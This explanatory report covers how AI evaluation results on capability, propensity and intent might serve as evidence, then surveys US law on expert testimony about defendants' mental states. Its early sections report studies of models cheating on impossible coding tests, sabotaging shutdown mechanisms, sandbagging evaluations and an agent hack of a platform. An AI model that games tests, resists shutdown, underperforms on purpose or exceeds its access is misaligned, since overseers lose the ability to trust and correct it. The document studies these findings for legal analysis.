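# AI Evaluation Findings on Capability and Intent as Evidence in Courts and Regulatory Decisions

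## What do AI evaluations find, and when does the law ask about intent?

An AI evaluation is a structured test of an AI system. The system is usually a large language model, which is a program trained on a great deal of text to produce text, or an agent, which is a model with tools that let it browse the web, run code or log in to other computers. Developers test their systems before release, and outside evaluators test some of them again. The results have started to matter to regulators. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice calls on developers to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to their models but does not specify what that means in practice, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026).

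Evaluation results can be useful in court because someone who sues or prosecutes over harm that an AI system caused will want to show what the system could do, how it tended to behave and, often, what somebody intended. Much of the law depends on intent. For example, a killing may be murder or manslaughter depending on what the killer had in mind. Some evaluators now report whether a system's behaviour looks aimed at an outcome, and people could easily mistake such a finding for one of "intent" in the legal sense.

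### Capability, propensity and intent

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when evaluators try to draw out its best performance. For example, a tester might give a model a program with a security flaw and record whether the model exploits it. Propensity is how often a system does something under stated conditions, whatever the reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same two terms for what models can do and how they tend to behave, and judges current methods unreliable for assessing either. An intent evaluation tests whether a system behaves as it does because it is aiming at a given outcome.

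In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models cheat on coding tests. They altered the automatic tests for ordinary coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, the instructions might call for a function that returns 2 while the test accepts only 3. A model can pass only by breaking the instructions, so they call the pass rate a cheating rate. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, cheated on 76% of a set of repairs to real software projects and on 2.9% of a set of short programming puzzles. On a variant of the puzzles, its rate was 92% under the loosest prompt, which told it to follow the specification and pass all the tests, even though it could not do both. The rate fell to 1% under the strictest prompt, which told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. GPT-5's rate therefore depends on the tasks and the prompt, and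 the rate alone does not establish cheating, because a model that passes an impossible test may be gaming the check or may be following the instruction to pass.

Ability does not bring tendency with it. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a system with strong communication skills and little tendency to manipulate, which will do worse at persuasion than its skills suggest. The two quantities even need different mathematics. For a capability they use a standard formula from educational testing:

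P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the steepness of the curve, and σ a function that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they multiply a rising curve by a falling one:

P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Now θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between the lower limit b₁ and the upper limit b₂ (A scales the peak to 1). For example, suppose a system must choose between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth most on average, but a very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one takes the 1% chance of $500. In the experiments, ability and propensity together predicted the models' behaviour better than either did alone. The experiments used easy multiple-choice questions and prompts that pushed the models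 one way or the other, so they are stronger evidence that ability and propensity differ than evidence about any product in use.

A model's tendency to act in some way, however strong, does not show why it acts that way either. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models, several of which sometimes sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down. That establishes a capability and a propensity. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* examined whether self-preservation explained the behaviour in one of those models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by analysing the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought) and changing the prompt. The reasoning suggested a misguided effort to finish the task, and the resistance vanished once the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority. These findings count heavily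 against a strong drive to stay switched on, though a weak survival aim that gives way to a clear order would produce the same result.

Incompetence is another rival explanation. A coding agent that deletes files without being asked may be pursuing a different objective, or it may have misread the instruction. *Scheming in the wild* (2026), a study of reported incidents, calls the boundary between the two inherently blurred, and its scoring treats doubtful cases as ordinary errors. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses the chain of thought to separate harms that were the agent's goal from harms it caused by mistake while pursuing a harmless goal. Rarity does not show that a behavior was a mistake, since a person who robs one bank in forty years still meant to rob it.

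### Elicitation, and why a failed test is weaker evidence

Elicitation is the work evaluators do to bring out a behaviour or ability, including writing prompts, attaching tools and sometimes giving the model extra training. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence, which is having a capability, from performance, which is showing it. Evaluators observe only performance, which depends on their elicitation effort, so an unqualified statement that a model "cannot" do something describes only its performance in one test set-up. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the testing organisation METR found that on certain agent tasks, changing the elicitation affected the results much more than changing the model version.

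A model's success on a test is therefore stronger evidence than its failure. If a model exploits a flaw under fair conditions, it can exploit that flaw, even if it fails in later tests. If it fails, the reason may be a poor prompt or the lack of the right tool. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) cites a cybersecurity benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the flaws of one common type, and attributes the low score to weak elicitation. Evaluators may also lack time or access. Charnock and colleagues note that two outside teams had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that the guardrails on a released product can hide what the underlying model can do.

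The system itself may underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that experiments have shown it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) analyses the problem formally and finds that a system that can draw every distinction its evaluator draws can also imitate a weaker system exactly. Stronger elicitation does not remove that limit, but a more discerning evaluator can. Behavioural tests alone therefore give a lower bound on capability, but no upper bound unless the system cooperates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly notes that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst possible.

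Failed tests still have some value, and a long, well-equipped search that finds nothing has more value than a single failed prompt. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists. Successes can also mislead, for instance when the test questions were in the model's training data.

### The mental element

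In a trial, the jury, or the judge where there is no jury, decides what happened and is called the trier of fact. Ordinary witnesses mostly describe what they saw and heard, while expert witnesses may offer opinions that draw on specialist knowledge. An ultimate issue is a question the trier of fact must answer to decide the case. Rule 704 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence limits what experts may say about one such issue, a criminal defendant's state of mind. The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is not good enough. Prosecutors must prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, while a civil claimant usually has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. The burden also affects how useful a capability test that the system failed is as evidence. Such a result may be of some use to a defendant who needs only to raise a doubt, but it is weak support for a developer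 who has to satisfy a regulator that the system lacks an ability.

Most serious crimes also have a mental element, or mens rea, which is the state of mind the prosecution must prove alongside the act. The usual American reference point is the *Model Penal Code*, a template for state legislatures that the American Law Institute published in 1962. It sets out four levels of mental state, which are easiest to understand through a case.

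Suppose a company sells the use of an AI agent. A customer asks the agent to compile a list of freight prices. The agent finds a password in a public file, uses it to enter another firm's server without permission, copies the prices and completes the list. The company's managers might have been in any of these positions:

| Level | What the Code requires as to a result | The managers in the server case |
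|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is the person's conscious object to cause the result | They set the agent up in order to get into other firms' servers |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | They wanted only price lists, but knew the agent was practically certain to enter a server to get them |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct | They read test reports of such entries and released the agent with no safeguard |
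| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, and the failure to see it is a gross deviation from reasonable care | They never tested for it, though any careful company would have |

Proof of a more culpable mental state satisfies a rule that requires a less culpable one. Some offences require no mental element, so no one has to prove intent.

Justice Elena Kagan illustrated the top two levels in the Supreme Court case *Borden v. United States* (2021, FindLaw). A driver who steers at a hated neighbour acts with purpose. A getaway driver who sees a pedestrian ahead and drives on anyway acts with knowledge, although he would prefer a clear road. As the American Law Institute (2021) summarises her opinion, a person's desires don't affect whether they act with knowledge. The difference between levels can change a prison sentence by years. Borden faced a 15-year minimum sentence instead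 of a 10-year maximum, and avoided it because one of his earlier convictions was for an offence that required only recklessness.

English law instead distinguishes direct from oblique intent. Direct intent means acting in order to bring about an outcome, and corresponds to purpose in the Model Penal Code. Oblique intent means acting while virtually certain that an outcome will follow, without aiming at it, and corresponds to knowledge of a result. Recklessness and negligence do not count as intent. The leading case is the House of Lords' *R v Woollin* (1998), in which a father had killed his three-month-old son by throwing him on to a hard surface. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to injure the child seriously. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intent if the father had appreciated a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The Lords held that this blurred the line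 between intention and recklessness, and replaced the murder conviction with one for manslaughter. Lord Steyn explained that, for murder, a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result, but added that "intent" need not mean the same thing throughout the criminal law. Under the Code, "intentionally" means only "purposely". An expert's statement that "the system intended to enter the server" therefore has no definite legal meaning by itself. Alhajri's 2021 article on the case, also titled *R v Woollin*, found significant differences between countries as well.

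The two forms of intent call for different evidence. Oxford University Press's guidance for students explains that someone who acts in order to kill intends to kill even if he thinks the plan will probably fail. The virtual-certainty test matters only where the result was not the aim. A propensity figure therefore does little to prove purpose, which depends on the reason for the act. It can be relevant to knowledge or recklessness, but only if someone had seen it. If an agent enters servers without permission in 1% of runs, its managers can expect any given run to pass without incident, but the chance of at least one entry in a thousand independent runs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%. Whether near-certainty of some entry amounts to knowledge of a particular entry is a legal question that a more precise rate would not answer.

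### Whose mind?

Several minds may be at issue in the server case, and evidence about one can easily be mistaken for evidence about another. The case is hypothetical, but agents have done similar things in practice. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers a multi-day hack of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents.

The customer using the agent asked for a price list and, on these facts, gave no thought to anyone's server. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) classes such events as unintentional harm, meaning harm by an agent that its operator did not seek. The agent may have misread its goal or pursued it too far, or the operator may have configured the task badly. An outsider with no connection to the company or the customer may also have planted an instruction on a web page that the agent then followed, in which case only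 the outsider had a guilty purpose.

What the developer or deployer (here the same company) knew or intended is proved with ordinary evidence, such as emails, design documents and the test reports that managers had read. Evaluation findings are treated as information the company knew or ought to have known. Using them this way does not require deciding whether the agent has a mind.

The Code is harder to apply to the agent itself, because its "person" covers human beings and, where relevant, corporations and unincorporated associations, and its definitions refer to conscious objects and conscious disregard. Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, start from the position that AI systems are not legal persons, so liability must fall on humans. They worry that it may fall on no one, because the developer lacked the required state of mind and the user was too far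 removed from the decision. They propose measuring functional intent, which they define by patterns of behaviour, without any claim about consciousness. Their measure scores a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, persistence and coherence, and averages the five scores. They describe it as a proposal that has not yet been validated, and they intend it to set the level of human oversight rather than to convict anyone. *How to Count AIs* (2026) likewise uses words such as "want" in a purely behavioural sense.

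*Operational Agency* (2026) proposes using an AI system's goal-directedness as a proxy for mens rea, because courts already infer human intent from conduct. In one of its examples, a system's reward function, the score that training pushes it to maximise, explicitly favours getting round copyright protection. The article would treat that as direct evidence of specific intent to infringe. It may well be, but it is most naturally read as evidence of the intent of whoever wrote the reward function, rather than the system's own.

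Suppose evaluators rerun the server task and find that the agent can use a stray password, does so in a fair share of runs, and stops when the prices are available elsewhere. They could fairly report that the entries served to complete the list. A lawyer will want a statement that the agent or the company intended them. The evaluators understand the tests but may not know which meaning of intent the law applies. The trier of fact gets the legal standard from the judge but may never have seen an evaluation before. Which of them should decide whether the test results show intent?

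## What may an expert say about a defendant's state of mind in a US criminal trial?

Rule 704(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence forbids expert witnesses in federal criminal trials from saying whether the defendant had the mental state that the crime requires. The Supreme Court read this ban narrowly in *Diaz v. United States* (2024), ruling 6–3 that a government expert could tell the jury that most people who drive drugs across the border know they are doing so, even though the defendant's knowledge was the only issue in dispute.

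### From the ultimate-issue rule to Rule 704

By the late 1800s several American states had adopted the ultimate-issue rule, which barred witnesses from giving their own answer to a question the jury had to decide. The rule was meant to keep witnesses from taking over the jury's job and leaving jurors, in the words of an 1873 Illinois case, with "no other duty but that of recording the finding" of the witness. Witnesses could still give evidence that bore on the question. For example, an expert could testify that malpractice could have caused a patient's condition, but not that it did. In one dispute over a will, a witness could describe the woman's mental condition when she made it, but not say whether she had the mental capacity to make one.

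Critics pointed out that jurors can always disbelieve a witness, so an opinion does not take the decision away from them. John Henry Wigmore, who wrote a leading treatise on evidence, called the rule "impracticable and misconceived" because it kept out testimony on the questions where jurors most needed help. The rule also led to odd wording. According to the drafting committee's note to its replacement, the Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 704. Opinion on Ultimate Issue* (2010), doctors had to say "might or could" when they meant "did". A witness could call the accused insane but could not say that he was unable to tell right from wrong. Courts ignored the rule when they wanted an opinion on whether someone was drunk or how fast a car was going.

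Rule 704 ended the ultimate-issue rule in federal courts in 1975. Its general provision, now Rule 704(a), reads: "An opinion is not objectionable just because it embraces an ultimate issue." An opinion must still help the jury, and the advisory committee expected judges to keep excluding opinions that merely tell jurors what result to reach. This limit matters most in civil cases.

The 1975 rule had no exceptions until 1984, when Congress added Rule 704(b) after the trial of John Hinckley Jr. Hinckley had shot and wounded President Ronald Reagan and three other men on 30 March 1981. He claimed at his trial that he was insane, and experts for both sides told the jury whether they thought he was. The jury found him not guilty by reason of insanity, which surprised many people.

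*Resurrection of the Ultimate Issue Rule* (Braswell, 1988) notes that Congress did not limit the exception to insanity. Congress was partly concerned that experts were going beyond what they knew. According to a Senate report quoted in *Modus Operandi and Mindreading in Diaz v. United States* (Affron, 2025), a psychiatrist who goes beyond medical concepts must "infer or intuit" how those concepts relate to legal or moral ideas such as free will. A psychiatrist may therefore still tell a jury that the defendant has schizophrenia and describe the symptoms, but the jury decides what this shows about the defendant's state of mind at the time of the act.

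### What Rule 704(b) covers

Each part of the rule narrows when it applies. Suppose prosecutors in the server case from the previous section charge a manager with a crime that requires the manager to have known that the agent would enter another firm's server.

| Words of the rule | What they cover | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| "In a criminal case" | The prosecution of the manager | A claim for damages by the firm that owns the server |
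| "an expert witness" | A specialist's opinion, whichever side calls the specialist | A colleague's account of what the manager said about the entries |
| "state an opinion about whether" | The conclusion that the manager knew, or did not know | Facts from which the jury could infer knowledge, such as which test reports reached the manager |
| "the defendant" | The manager | The customer, who is not on trial |
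| "a mental state or condition" that is an element of the crime or of a defence | Knowledge, or insanity if the manager pleads it | The manager's hope of a bonus, if the offence does not ask about motive |

The same person may count as an ordinary witness for one purpose and an expert for another. In an August 2025 Ninth Circuit memorandum, reproduced in FlawFinder (2025), a defendant argued that a police officer's testimony about videos related to a shooting violated Rule 704(b). The judges classed it as ordinary witness testimony and held that Rule 704 did not apply.

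Whether a mental state is an element also depends on the charge. In *USA v. Castro Alavez* (Desai, 2026), a man went to collect a package that contained nearly five kilograms of a methamphetamine mixture. He said he knew that it probably held drugs, but not which drug or how much. To get the heavier sentence for attempted possession, prosecutors had to prove that he intended to possess at least 500 grams of a methamphetamine mixture, but they did not have to prove this for conspiracy. An expert's opinion that he meant to obtain methamphetamine would therefore be a conclusion on an element of the attempted possession charge, but not of the conspiracy charge.

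### *Diaz v. United States*

In August 2020 Delilah Diaz drove up to a border crossing from Mexico into the United States. An officer tried to roll down a rear window, felt resistance and heard a crunch inside the door. Officers then found 56 packages of methamphetamine in the door panels and under the carpet in the boot. The drugs weighed just over 54 pounds and had an estimated retail value of $368,550.

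Prosecutors charged Diaz with importing methamphetamine, so they had to prove that she had transported it "knowingly". She did not dispute that the drugs were in the car, but said that the car belonged to her boyfriend and that she did not know what was in it. Lawyers call this a "blind mule" defence (a mule is a courier). However, she had seen this boyfriend two or three times at most, and did not know his phone number or where he lived. She also had a second phone, which she said came from a friend she did not want to identify.

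The prosecution planned to call Andrew Flood, a special agent with Homeland Security Investigations, as an expert on drug-trafficking organisations. Diaz objected that if he said traffickers never use unknowing couriers, he would in effect be saying she knew. The trial judge partly agreed, ruling that Flood could say most couriers know about the drugs, but not that all do.

Flood told the jury that "in most circumstances, the driver knows". He explained that traffickers who used an unknowing courier could not be sure where the drugs would end up, and would then have to get them out of the car without anyone noticing. On cross-examination he accepted that traffickers sometimes use unknowing couriers and that he had not worked on Diaz's case. The defence's own expert, a car mechanic, testified that a driver would have had no way to suspect that the car held drugs.

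The jury convicted Diaz. Before the judge sentenced her to 84 months in prison, she confessed that she had invented the boyfriend and volunteered for the trip. The jury was therefore right, but that does not settle whether it should have heard Flood's opinion.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the conviction because Flood had given no "explicit opinion" on Diaz's own state of mind. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had taken the opposite view in 2002. According to DLG Learning Center's *Couriers Consciousness and the Court*, it held that an expert who testifies that traffickers rarely use unknowing couriers gives the "functional equivalent" of a forbidden opinion. The Supreme Court took Diaz's case to settle the disagreement and ruled against her, 6–3, in June 2024.

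### "Most" and "all"

Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, explained the limit with an arson trial. At common law, arson required malice. Suppose an expert testifies that all people in the defendant's position set fires maliciously. The expert has broken the rule even without naming the defendant, because the defendant is one of those people. An expert who says "most" leaves room for exceptions, and the jury has to decide whether the defendant is one of them. Flood had said only "most", so he had given no opinion about Diaz's state of mind.

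Diaz's lawyers argued that dictionaries define "about" as "concerning", and that Flood's testimony concerned whether she knew. Thomas replied that the rule bars an opinion "about whether" the defendant had the mental state, which means a conclusion on that point. He added that Rule 704(b) is an exception to Rule 704(a), which allows opinions that include the ultimate issue, and that an exception can only remove something the general rule allows. Diaz's reading would also bar opinions that merely related to the ultimate issue, which even the old ultimate-issue rule had permitted.

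Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined the majority and wrote separately to stress that defendants need this kind of evidence too. A psychiatrist could tell jurors that when people with schizophrenia as severe as the defendant's commit violence, it is generally because they do not appreciate that it is wrong. Experts on domestic abuse could describe how victims typically react to aggression, which may support a claim of self-defence. Jackson also noted that Diaz's lawyers accepted that the dissent's reading would have excluded their mechanic's testimony.

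Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. He took it as beyond dispute that the rule would have barred Flood from saying that Diaz herself "most likely knew", and he saw no real difference between saying this of Diaz and saying it of a group that includes her. He also questioned where the majority's line would end, since the next expert might say that couriers "almost always" know, or that 99% of them do. The Court would then have to draw another line or admit all such testimony.

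Gorsuch also pointed out that government agents used to testify that all couriers know they are carrying drugs. Courts often admitted that testimony, until evidence of unknowing couriers forced the government to drop the claim. He thought prosecutors did not need Flood's testimony because they could have relied on the value of the drugs and the holes in Diaz's story, the kind of evidence they routinely use.

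### Does "most people in her position know" leave the jury a real question?

Even if nearly every courier knows, Diaz might not have. The claim that most couriers know would be true if only 51% did, so by itself it falls well short of proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

How open the question is depends on the number. Suppose jurors took the expert's figure as their starting point and then considered the evidence about Diaz herself. In terms of odds:

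odds that she knew = starting odds × (probability of the evidence if she knew ÷ probability of the evidence if she did not)

The evidence about the defendant might be three times as probable if she did not know as if she did. If 60% of couriers know, the starting odds that she knew are 1.5 to 1, and the evidence reduces them to 0.5 to 1, or a 33% chance. If 99% know, the odds fall from 99 to 1 to 33 to 1, or a 97% chance. The same defence evidence would make an acquittal almost certain in the first case and leave the jury close to convicting in the second. Jurors don't calculate like this, but the example shows why Gorsuch's worry about 99% is serious. The majority's test depends on whether the expert says "most" or "all", and "most" covers both 60% and 99%.

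The choice of group matters too. Flood spoke of drivers who carry drugs, but the share who know about the drugs might be quite different among drivers who had borrowed the car from someone they barely knew. It is also unclear how anyone could measure either rate, because couriers have a reason to deny that they knew. Gorsuch suspected that the evidence was circular. If an agent's testimony that most couriers know about the drugs helps convict a defendant, that conviction further supports the same testimony at the next trial.

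Affron mainly objects that Flood's statement works like propensity evidence, which to lawyers means evidence that someone tends to commit crimes. Evaluators use "propensity" more broadly. Prosecutors may not use a defendant's own past crimes to argue that she probably did it again. Since Diaz admitted carrying the drugs, "most drivers know" meant much the same as "most drivers like her are guilty", and Affron argues that other people's crimes should be no easier to use against her than her own. A defendant can at least try to show that her own past differs from the present charge, but she can do little to answer evidence about what strangers did.

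He would have let Flood testify, as the prosecution first proposed, that traffickers generally do not entrust large quantities of drugs to people who are unaware of them. That claim is about how trafficking organisations work, which Flood had studied, whereas "the driver knows" is a claim about what drivers think. Similarly, Affron would let an expert describe how bookkeepers tend to keep their ledgers, but not say that most bookkeepers with errors in their ledgers intend to falsify them.

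The first wording is easier to check, because a defence lawyer can ask the agent which organisations he has studied. But the change protects the defendant less than Affron suggests, because jurors who hear that traffickers rarely use unknowing couriers will infer that most couriers know. Affron would also leave in place a Ninth Circuit ruling that allowed an expert to say that traffickers would never have entrusted the drugs to an unknowing dupe. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the majority's ban on "all".

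The majority's best reply is that jurors who have never met a drug courier may wrongly assume that unknowing couriers are common, or that they don't exist, and an expert can correct either mistake. A broader ban would deprive defendants of the same help. This is a good reason to admit general evidence about a group when someone has measured the rate properly, but a weaker reason to admit an agent's claim about "most" couriers without a measured rate.

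### What the courts have done since

Reuters Legal News (2024) predicted within weeks of the decision that both prosecutors and defendants would use experts on states of mind much more. The Ninth Circuit has since applied the distinction between "most" and "all" to a case in which the expert gave the two halves of the argument separately.

Sylvia Olivas's brother led a California street gang from prison. The government's expert, Rene Enriquez, was a former member of the Mexican Mafia, which had links to the gang. He testified that "secretaries", the trusted members who carry messages to and from leaders in prison, know "everything" about the gang's activities. Later he said that Olivas was a secretary. Together, these statements implied that Olivas knew about the gang's activities, and the conspiracy charges against her required knowledge or intent.

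The Supreme Court sent the case back for the Ninth Circuit to reconsider after *Diaz*. In *USA v. Olivas*, Judge Nelson (2025) read *Diaz* as suggesting that an expert may not testify that everyone in a group has a certain state of mind and then place the defendant in that group. He assumed, without deciding, that Enriquez's statements together broke this rule.

Olivas still lost her appeal. Her lawyer had not objected to the testimony under Rule 704(b) at trial, so the court could reverse only for a plain error, meaning one that the trial judge should have noticed without an objection. Each statement was permissible by itself, and hours of other testimony separated them. Enriquez had also used words like "usually" and "typically" of secretaries, so jurors might not have taken "everything" to apply to all of them. Olivas's own calls, messages and prison visits also provided strong evidence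 against her. After this ruling, a defence lawyer needs to remember the general statement and object as soon as the expert puts the defendant in the group.

### Other rules that may keep the testimony out

Testimony that Rule 704(b) does not bar must still satisfy the other rules of evidence. Justices Jackson and Gorsuch both emphasised this, although they disagreed about the case.

Rule 402 requires evidence to be relevant, meaning it must make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. Gorsuch argued against the government that if Flood's opinion was not about Diaz's state of mind, it was hard to see how it could be relevant to it. This is his weakest point, and Affron does not accept it. The share of couriers who know they are carrying drugs can make it more probable that Diaz knew, even though it is not a conclusion about her.

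Rule 403 is more promising for defendants. It lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence. Gorsuch thought that testimony about what "most" people think does little to show what one person thought, and that jurors may trust a government agent's judgment over their own. The government conceded that defendants may raise Rule 403 against such testimony. Jackson added that judges can tell jurors how to treat it, and that defence lawyers can attack it on cross-examination.

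Under Rule 702, an expert must be qualified, and the testimony must be reliable and help the jury. Gorsuch doubted that any claim about other people's past thoughts could meet these requirements. Affron is less confident in the rule, citing data from a brief by criminal defence lawyers as evidence that reliability standards have little effect in criminal cases.

The Ninth Circuit did enforce it in *Castro Alavez*. Police had found drawings of Jesus Malverde and Santa Muerte, whom the court calls Mexican patron saints, in the defendant's bag, and a detective told the jury that drug traffickers pray to them for protection and wealth. The detective had twenty years of police experience and more than 300 drug investigations, but he had taken only two classes on religious imagery and had come across Malverde in only one other case. The court held that admitting this testimony was plain error,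 but upheld the convictions because the other evidence was extensive and included the defendant's admissions.

The ruling did not depend on Rule 704(b), but its reasoning suggests how a defence lawyer could question a witness like Flood. His long experience may qualify him to describe how traffickers hide and move drugs, but the lawyer could still ask how it taught him what proportion of drivers know what they are carrying.

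## What may an expert say in civil cases and in other countries?

Rule 704(b) applies only in criminal cases, so no federal rule specifically restricts expert opinions on mental states when someone sues a company for damages. An expert in a US civil case may give an opinion on an ultimate issue but may not state a legal conclusion. Most judges also stop experts from saying what a company knew or intended. England, Australia and Canada also allow opinions on ultimate issues, with different rules on when an expert may testify. French law forbids technical experts appointed by civil courts from making any legal assessment.

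### Legal conclusions in US civil cases

A legal conclusion is an opinion that applies a legal standard to the facts, such as "this was fraud". Rule 704(a) of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows opinions on ultimate issues, but judges still exclude legal conclusions. The drafting committee's note illustrates the difference with a man, T, who made a will. A lawyer may not ask an expert "Did T have capacity to make a will?" but may ask whether T had enough mental capacity to know what he owned and who his natural heirs were, and to form a rational plan for dividing his property.

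Both questions are about T's mind, and the answer to either could decide the case. The first is a problem because jurors can't tell what the witness means by "capacity", since a doctor's standard may be stricter or looser than the law's. The second puts the legal test into ordinary words, so the doctor can answer about T's understanding and the jury can check each part against the other evidence. The example shows that experts in civil cases may give opinions about a person's mental state.

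In Marx v. Diners' Club, a 1977 decision of the Second Circuit (the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont), an expert's testimony strayed far from the facts. The Fugazy family had sold their travel business to Diners' Club for unregistered shares. Diners promised that, if asked, it would promptly file the papers to register the shares and use its "best efforts" to make the registration effective. The sellers asked in April 1969, Diners filed in late August, and the registration never took effect. On the last day of a three-week trial, the sellers called Stanley Friedman, a securities lawyer. He told the jury that "best efforts" meant an absolute duty to do everything necessary, that Diners should have filed by about 20 June, and that none of its excuses was valid. The jury awarded the sellers $533,000.

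Judge Gurfein, writing for the appeals court, ordered a new trial on the contract claim. Friedman could have described the steps that lawyers and companies usually follow to register shares, so that the jury could compare Diners' conduct with them. In an earlier case he had properly testified that six to eight weeks should have been enough, because others had already done much of the work. But explaining the law was the judge's job, and the jury already had the letters from which Friedman concluded that Diners had no excuse. Gurfein wrote that in other securities cases, too, an expert may say whether a method of trading was normal but not whether it was illegal manipulation.

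The trial judge had told Diners' lawyers that they could deal with Friedman by cross-examining him. Gurfein thought cross-examination would "invite disaster", because a stubborn expert would repeat his opinion and the repetition would impress the jury. Jurors might even believe that the expert knew more law than the judge.

Gurfein also criticised Friedman for treating a median as a deadline. Across all sorts of companies, the median time for a registration to take effect was 70 days after filing. Gurfein accepted that this figure could be a starting point, but the jury had to decide whether Diners had acted reasonably in its own circumstances. A propensity figure for AI agents in general would have the same weakness in a negligence case, because it would not show whether one company took reasonable care with one agent.

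The same appeals court, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, considered legal conclusions again in *Hygh v. Jacobs* (1992), in which an officer had broken a man's cheekbones while arresting him. The man's expert, Professor Terry Cox, cited a study in which he had taken part and testified that a flashlight is much more likely to cause injury than a baton. He also said that the officer's force was not "warranted under the circumstances" and that his conduct was "totally improper". The first statement gave jurors a fact they probably did not know, but the others answered the legal question for them. According to LexPlug's summary of *Hygh v. Jacobs*, federal courts must exclude expert testimony that expresses a legal conclusion, but a mistake in admitting it may be harmless if the other evidence is strong and the judge instructs the jury properly. The officer still had to pay $216,000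 for excessive force.

UNC School of Government's *Use of Force Experts* treats Hygh as the leading case on such witnesses and describes a more useful kind of testimony. A defendant who claimed self-defence had to explain why one of his bullets had hit the victim in the back. His expert proposed to testify that a person can turn 90 degrees faster than someone who has decided to shoot can pull the trigger. The trial court excluded this testimony, but it seems worth hearing because few jurors would know this fact and they would still decide whether the defendant acted in self-defence.

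Courts apply the limit inconsistently. In *Donna L. Crawford v. R. L. Bundick*, the Eighth Circuit upheld a trial judge's decision to admit an expert's opinion that a deputy's use of deadly force was proper. This opinion seems very similar to what Cox was not supposed to say, but the losing side had not argued that it was a legal conclusion, so the case is weak authority for admitting one. Ehrhardt (1990), in *Conflict Concerning Expert Witnesses and Legal Conclusions*, found that courts had no clear understanding of when an expert may state a legal conclusion, and that the Federal Rules do not directly address the question.

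Many legal terms are also ordinary words, which is part of the difficulty. An engineer who calls a product "unsafe" may mean only that it fails more often than similar products, but a juror may take the word to mean that the manufacturer broke the law. The drafting committee's remedy also works here. The engineer can give the failure rate and say what a safer design would have cost, and leave the jury to decide whether the manufacturer was negligent.

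### What a company knew or intended

Lawyers who sue companies often want an expert to read the company's internal documents and tell the jury what its managers were thinking. Kaplan (2004), in *In Re Rezulin Products Liability Litigation*, gave the reasons many judges now cite for refusing to allow such testimony. Patients had sued Warner-Lambert over Rezulin, a drug they blamed for liver injuries. Several of their medical experts planned to testify about the motives, intent and state of mind of the company and others, including Food and Drug Administration (FDA) officials.

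Kaplan, a federal trial judge in New York, compared such witnesses to the "oath-helpers" of medieval trials, who knew nothing about the facts but swore that the accused was trustworthy. He excluded the testimony partly because the witnesses had no relevant expertise. Knowing how a drug damages the liver does not help a doctor work out why a company's managers acted as they did. He also thought the experts were arguing the patients' case, which was their lawyers' job.

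The jury also did not need the experts' help. Dr. Bell said that he "knows for sure" that the drug company Glaxo withdrew Rezulin for safety reasons, because its chairman had allegedly written this in a letter, which jurors could read for themselves. Dr. Avorn claimed that Warner-Lambert had "buried" laboratory results in an appendix to its application to the FDA. Kaplan pointed out that a lawyer could show the jury both documents and make the same argument. He excluded a third expert's suggestion of "negligence" or "something more serious" both for this reason and because it was a legal conclusion.

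The patients argued that Rule 704 allowed the testimony. They had a point, since Congress limited its ban on mental-state opinions to criminal defendants and could easily have included civil defendants. But Kaplan relied on Rule 702, which separately requires real expertise. A psychiatrist who has examined T can meet that requirement when testifying about T's understanding, but a liver specialist cannot meet it when testifying about the thinking of a drug company's board.

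Kaplan's reasons are convincing for plain letters and for doctors who speculate about business decisions, but less so for technical documents. Suppose a manager at the company in the server case received a table of test results showing that the agent had used stray passwords in 12 of 400 runs. Jurors may not know whether that is a lot, or whether the test setting resembled normal use. An expert can explain this to them, and they can then decide for themselves whether the manager understood the table.

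Most judges have followed Kaplan. Alexander (2024) surveyed federal rulings since 2011, mainly in large groups of similar lawsuits that one judge manages, and called exclusion the "decidedly majority position". He was writing for a blog aimed at lawyers who defend drug and device companies, so he had an interest in presenting the law this way, but the rulings he and others quote are genuine. Bexis (2011), on the same blog, quotes a Florida judge who called intent "a classic jury question and not one for experts". State courts have made similar orders. In New Jersey Courts' *In re AlloDerm Litigation* (2015), the judge barred all of the plaintiffs' medical and engineering experts from offering any opinion on the state of mind of the defendant, LifeCell.

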